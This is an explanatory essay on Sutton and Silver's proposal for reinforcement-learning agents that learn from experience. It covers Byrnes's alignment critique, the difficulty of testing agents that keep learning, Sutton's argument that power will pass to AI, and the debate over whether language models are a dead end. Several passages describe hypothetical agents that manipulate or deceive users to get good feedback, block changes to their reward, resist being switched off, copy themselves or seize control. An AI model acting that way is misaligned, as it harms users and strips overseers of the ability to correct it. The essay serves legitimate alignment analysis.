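Steven Byrnes works on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, which means making them pursue the goals their designers intend. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably be a reinforcement-learning agent. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argued that their scheme would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die.

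Byrnes starts with the fitness example, where an agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. If the reward also includes human feedback, the agent can score higher by forcing or manipulating the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every formula the upper level could choose has a flaw of this kind, so switching between formulas would not help.

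A second problem would remain even with a perfect reward. The agent judges its plans by its value function, which may be wrong about a plan unlike anything it has tried. It can correct such an error only after it has acted, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its own reward.

Byrnes does not expect AI agents to be kind by default. Most people have innate social drives, and he thinks language models pick up much of people's decent behaviour by imitating human text. An agent that learns mainly from grounded rewards would have neither source of kindness. On this view, the human data that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind has helped make language models safer.

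The two-level scheme answers part of the objection. If a weak fitness assistant overworks its user, the user complains and the reward changes. Byrnes accepts that this kind of repair works today and will keep working for some time. But it depends on people noticing the problem and on the agent being unable to stop them from fixing it. An agent that plans over months has a reason to interfere. If its ultimate goal is good feedback, as Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote, it gains by pressuring or deceiving the user into praising it. If it aims only to maximize its current reward formula, it gains by keeping the user from changing that formula. Silver and Sutton propose nothing that would remove either incentive.

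Byrnes's argument is weaker when he treats the worst outcome as nearly certain. Nobody has built such an agent, and an incentive does not show that it would find or prefer a harmful plan. One commenter on his post suggested that cheating might also hold back capabilities, because an agent that learns to write papers that only look good will not become a great scientist. Developers would therefore have to solve the problem to make progress. Byrnes replied that they could withhold reward until they were sure the work had succeeded. He thought this would be enough to build a profitable agent, but would stop working once the agent could seize control of the reward.

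Making the goals short-term would reduce the danger. A request to improve someone's fitness over the next hour gives an agent little reason to gain power. But agents with only short-term goals would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider a main advantage of their agents, and Byrnes thinks truly general AI probably needs such planning.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver defended the idea that an agent could respond to people's distress, but also said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. In his talks and interviews, Sutton has mostly questioned whether people need tight control over AI's goals. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told a 2023 panel that people with different goals manage to live together and that AI agents might do the same. The Shanghai Municipal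 Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reported that by September 2025 he was proposing "decentralized cooperation" as a sturdier alternative to a common purpose.

Byrnes answers this argument with the example of Europeans and Native Americans, who could have traded to the benefit of both, but Europeans gained more by taking Native Americans' land. Cooperation between groups with different goals lasts while it is in both sides' interest or while they care about each other, and a much more capable AI might not need anything people can offer.

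### Testing an agent that keeps learning

Testing a language model before release makes sense because people will use the same version that developers test. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that people use the last phase of training to make sure the model's knowledge is correct, "and then they freeze it after that". An agent that keeps learning starts to differ from the tested version as soon as people use it. Javed also expects copies of the same mind to learn different things from different experiences, so developers would learn less and less about the other copies by testing one.

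Some of what these agents learn could be harmful. Sutton told Patel that AI systems may one day absorb knowledge directly from copies they have sent out to learn, and warned that this knowledge could contain viruses or "hidden goals". He described keeping a constantly changing mind coherent as Oak's biggest ambition, which means nobody yet knows how to do it. Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that he also expects open-ended learning to bring a further set of severe alignment problems.

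Developers would therefore have to keep testing the agent after release as well as before it. They could keep a copy of the tested version and return to it if later checks went badly, though the agent would lose whatever it had learned since. They would also need to catch the change in time. Silver and Sutton see an agent's ability to learn to work around faulty hardware as an advantage, but the same ability might help it work around a deliberate restriction.

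### Succession to AI

Sutton's relaxed attitude to control rests partly on his belief that people will not keep it. He gave Patel a four-step argument that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it:

1. No government or organisation can set a single course for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level but go on to superintelligence.
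4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks people should welcome this. They have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, and success would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also sees it as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the AIs they design and so can improve them deliberately. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these AIs as humanity's offspring or as strangers. He added that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change.

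Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them reassuring. He pointed out that anyone would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis, even though they would be human. He also argued that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s had good reason to ask what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Patel compared AI to children. Parents should not dictate their children's careers, he said, but they can raise them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

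Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but noted that parents still teach their children to be honest. This is a good reply, because the lack of agreement in Sutton's first step makes AI hard to stop but doesn't make it pointless to influence its goals. Someone has to choose the reward for every agent of the kind Sutton proposes. The fourth step also leaves open how the powerful will treat everyone else. Byrnes observes that working adults could take everything their retired parents own, but don't because they care about their parents.

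Sutton told Patel that people should concentrate on their own lives and local goals, since trying to dictate the future of the world leads to conflict. He accepted that they could pass on general principles, and suggested that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". An AI that respected this would need to care whether people had really consented. A reward based on their feedback would not guarantee that if the AI could influence what they reported.

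## Are language models a dead end? The dispute and the evidence (September 2025 to December 2026)

The September 2025 interview with Patel is titled "Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end", but Sutton never used that phrase in it. The closest he came was saying that trying to get by without a goal is "starting in the wrong place". He also said it was surprising how well neural networks handle language, and in 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that language models were "an amazing scientific breakthrough" covering perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He complains that the field treats this quarter as the whole, and that a network trained on text is a poor base for the rest.

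### Predicting people and predicting the world

Patel opened with a common view, that a network must build a model of the world to predict trillions of words about it. Sutton disagreed. He argued that a language model imitates people, who have world models, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. For example, to predict whether a shelf will hold a heavy box, a language model would use what it has learned from people's writing about shelves. Sutton's agent would predict the result, put the box on the shelf, and correct its world model if the shelf broke.

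Patel replied that a language model already predicts and then learns from its surprise. In pretraining this is literally true. The procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th word given the words before it. Less probable words add more to the sum. A word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

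Sutton answered that the next word is what the model should say, so it is an action rather than the world's response to one. After training, even this kind of correction stops. A model can predict a user's reply, but its weights don't change if the user replies differently.

The first half of that answer is weaker than the second. Much text, such as repair logs and laboratory reports, records what happened after somebody did something, and predicting it well takes some grasp of consequences. Patel added in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that people who refuse to call this a world model are defining the term by how the model was made and ignoring what it can do. That seems right, but it doesn't help a model detect an error in its picture of one particular shelf.

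### Goals, and what a reward can teach

Sutton follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that predicting the next word is a goal, Sutton said it couldn't be, because predicting the words doesn't influence them. Earlier in the interview he had made the stronger claim that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so nothing for prior knowledge to be about. In chess, by contrast, a player's hunch about a move can prove right or wrong because the game has a winner. Sutton therefore rejected the idea that pretraining gives a model a useful head start.

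This is a fair description of pretraining, but developers also trained the leading models of 2025 by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This gives the model the kind of standard of right and wrong that Sutton asks for. He conceded that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical review on LessWrong, describes his broader claim that language models lack goals as a form of essentialism, which no example of a model doing what it supposedly can't do would disprove.

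Checkable tasks also show why the head start from pretraining matters. A network with random weights, choosing among 50,000 tokens, would hit on one particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. In practice it would never earn a reward, so it would never learn. Patel made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold at mathematics olympiads, but only from a pretrained start, and that nobody knows how to do it from scratch.

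The amount a model can learn from a pass-or-fail mark depends on how often it passes. If it succeeds with probability p, one mark carries at most this many bits of information:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The outcome of a pass-or-fail attempt carries one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Pretraining raises the success rate from practically zero to a level where the model can learn from its attempts.

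But the same formula also supports Sutton's argument. The model gets at most one bit from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and Patel acknowledged that people and animals learn far more than that from what they observe. Sutton's agent would do so through its world model. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train it on everything it observes, but Patel had heard from researchers that the simplest way of doing this doesn't work very well.

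### An example of the "Bitter Lesson" and a likely victim of it

Many researchers defend large language models by citing Sutton's essay, which argued that general methods that exploit growing computation beat built-in human knowledge. Sutton agrees that language models turned enormous amounts of computation into ability, as the essay recommends. But they did it by training on human text, which is limited, and he expects systems that gather their own data to overtake them.

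Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle but always has been in practice, and he guessed that this is because researchers become psychologically attached to it. Khurram Javed gave Sequoia Capital a more commercial explanation. He said that a new approach will perform worse before it performs better, and that the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that.

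Patel answered with the example of AlphaGo, which learned from human games and still became superhuman, although AlphaZero became stronger without using any. He also borrowed the researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel. The supply is finite, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. Patel expected language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors along Sutton's lines. If Patel is right, Sutton could still be correct about the eventual form of AI despite being wrong about the starting point.

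In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, conceded more to Sutton. He agreed that people shape language models at every stage, from the training text to the choice of reinforcement-learning tasks, but doubted that anyone has a method less dependent on people that would work outside a closed game like Go. He also argued that animals, Sutton's favourite evidence, don't start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth because evolution has already set up its brain. It could not do this if it had to try out its muscles at random. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give billions of weights a sensible starting point before reinforcement learning.

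Sutton gave a partial answer in his remarks to Sequoia Capital. Digital agents can be copied, so a new one could start from what an old one has learned without training on the internet again. But somebody still has to produce the first capable agent, which is the problem Karpathy was talking about.

Sutton and Patel also argued at length about how children learn. Sutton said that infants don't learn by imitation, because nobody shows them which muscles to move. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. Karpathy agreed with Sutton on the narrow point about muscles, since a child who watches a demonstration still has to find the movements itself. The debate settles little about machines,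 because pretraining could be a good way to begin even if it is unlike anything in nature.

Sutton and Javed both argue against relying on artificial data to get around the limit on human text. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that doing so is "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny beside the real one. Javed objected that people have to decide which artificial data is worth having. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, for example, a company would first need experts who understood the problem. When the interviewer pointed out that self-driving cars learn well in simulators, Javed replied that engineers repair those simulators whenever they don't match the real world, and asked why the agent shouldn't do the repairs.

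Patel came to share part of this worry. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described a supply chain of companies building practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel (Patel, 2025). He was puzzled that people who expected human-like learners soon were enthusiastic about this work, since such learners would make it pointless.

### Whether learning in context counts

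In April 2025 Silver and Sutton counted adaptation in context as a form of learning. They also wrote that the shift to experience "may have already started, even for the large language models", citing AlphaProof and work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model developed its own problem-solving strategies when rewarded for correct answers. A year later Sutton was much less willing to credit language models with learning. When his interviewer at Sequoia Capital suggested that assistants learn by remembering things about their users, he answered that "their weights never change".

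His reason is that making a language model involved forming a great many new concepts, all in the weights, and he wants that process to continue. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier paper, since an agent can learn some things in context without being able to learn everything that way. But it does make the language model a leftover from the old era rather than a possible beginning of the new one.

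Karpathy thought Sutton had never properly responded to the point about context. He mentioned the text files in which coding assistants keep notes for later sessions, which store memory without changing the model's weights. Patel thought that if information could carry over beyond a model's input limit, models might learn to adapt over months as they already do within one session. He also suggested training a model to use fine-tuning on itself as a tool. He said he was unsure whether either idea would work.

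Patel raised the example of a new employee learning a job. Sutton replied that people become useful at work by getting to know their particular part of the world, which no one could have taught them in advance. Notes can hold much of this knowledge, such as who prefers short emails, but they are less obviously suited to a skill that takes months of practice. Javed also argued that the way a model uses its notes is itself fixed at the end of training.

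### "AI Creativity and Discovery"

In a mid-2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", Sutton drew a different distinction, between generating ideas and evaluating them. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as three steps: variation, evaluation and selective retention. A programmer looking for a faster sorting routine might write twenty versions, time them all and keep the best. A purely generative model can write the twenty versions but has no way to tell which is best, so when it produces something new and valuable, "it flickers away and is lost".

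Sutton credited several systems with true creativity because they have a way to evaluate what they produce. AlphaProof has a proof checker, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run the code it writes. He also listed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it is an awkward example for him because it learned mostly by supervised learning from shapes that scientists had already measured.

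The talk contains a larger concession than the interview did. Claude Code is a language model with tools and further training, so a system that began with human text can apparently make real discoveries. The remaining criticism applies to models that never test their output, which by 2026 no longer included the leading ones. The difficulty now is with tasks that can't be tested quickly, as a program can by running it. A research plan, for example, may take years to evaluate.

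### New mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that three of the manuscripts had a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

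Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until the model got ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

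These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models are a poor base for later learning, at least in mathematics. Silver and Sutton wrote, correctly, that existing human data could not contain new theorems, but models that started from that data have now proved some. Imitation alone may not have been enough to do this. Karpathy noted that the leading laboratories all add reinforcement learning, and a proof checker supplies the evaluation that Sutton's talk called for.

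The 722 manuscripts are also relevant to learning during use. The model received one prompt per problem, so it had little chance to gain experience of its subject while working. Most of what it needed must therefore have come from training.

The results in mathematics provide almost no evidence about world models. Sutton had treated mathematics as a separate case a year earlier because its rules are known. As he told Sequoia Capital, Lean determines exactly how each step changes the state of a proof, so the program never has to learn what its actions will do.

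### Research by experiment

A better test needs a subject where nobody can calculate the result in advance. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in programming skill would matter less. They compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt by any of 24 human experts on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments.

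This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't predict what will happen or adjust when something unexpected happens. Choosing a good next experiment requires having some idea of the possible results and using the results of the last experiment. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so Opus 5.5 presumably did this in context.

TasteVal's eight tasks all come from AI research, which people have written a great deal about and which happens on computers, where experiments can finish quickly. The results may not carry over to chemistry, where experiments are slower, or to robotics, where the surroundings are messier. TasteVal also measures learning only within one project, so it doesn't show whether a model would be a better researcher after a year of such projects, which is what Sutton wants from an agent.

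### Where the gains came from

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason at length before answering and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that several changes, including more computation spent on each answer, came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

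One index in that analysis, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the gains came in areas where people had built practice tasks, which fits Sutton's complaint that these systems still depend on human engineers.

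The case for pretraining has also grown stronger. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its base models, before any reinforcement learning, predict the company's own code. METR, an independent evaluator, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. On this measure, progress from supervised learning on human data has sped up since Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that it was "demonstrably slowing".

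The measure covers one company and one kind of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Sutton could welcome the emphasis on algorithms, but these improvements went into models before their release.

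There is much less to report on models learning while in use. The best example is Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Javed told Sequoia Capital that, as far as he understood, Cursor collects data from many people using its Tab autocomplete model and then updates the model in one batch. He counts this, and similar updates to Cursor's Composer model, as continual learning. Batching helps limit catastrophic forgetting, but it also means that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to, as he put it, "fight with 100,000 other people".

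Cursor's method is consistent with both sides of the argument. The model learns from what happens when people use it, as Sutton recommends, and can keep what it learned beforehand. So far, though, the large gains have come from training, partly because nobody has a reliable way to make models learn from use. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which method works today than of which would be better if both worked.

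Expectations have still changed. In an October 2025 interview excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy said that fixing the weaknesses of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. Patel had also put superintelligence most of a decade away. He revised that forecast in November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Sutton had already set mathematics apart from other fields, so TasteVal is probably better evidence for the forecast about AI research. Neither TasteVal nor the progress in mathematics is much evidence for the forecast about fields that depend on slow physical experiments.

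### Oak Lab's bet

Sutton has not changed his position. In July 2026 he and Javed left Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. In his announcement, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). David Silver has also started his own company.

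Oak Lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more power than that. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculated that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve by a factor of about 100 in ten years, so the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today to reach 20 watts by then. Javed believes the right algorithms could already run it on less than 2,000 watts.

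Neither of them has shown such an agent at any level of power use. The more immediate goal is to make deep networks learn continually by giving each weight its own step size and steadily introducing new units. Sutton hopes to have that working within a couple of years. The company plans to stay small at first because, Javed said, everyone it hires "has to come to see what we see".
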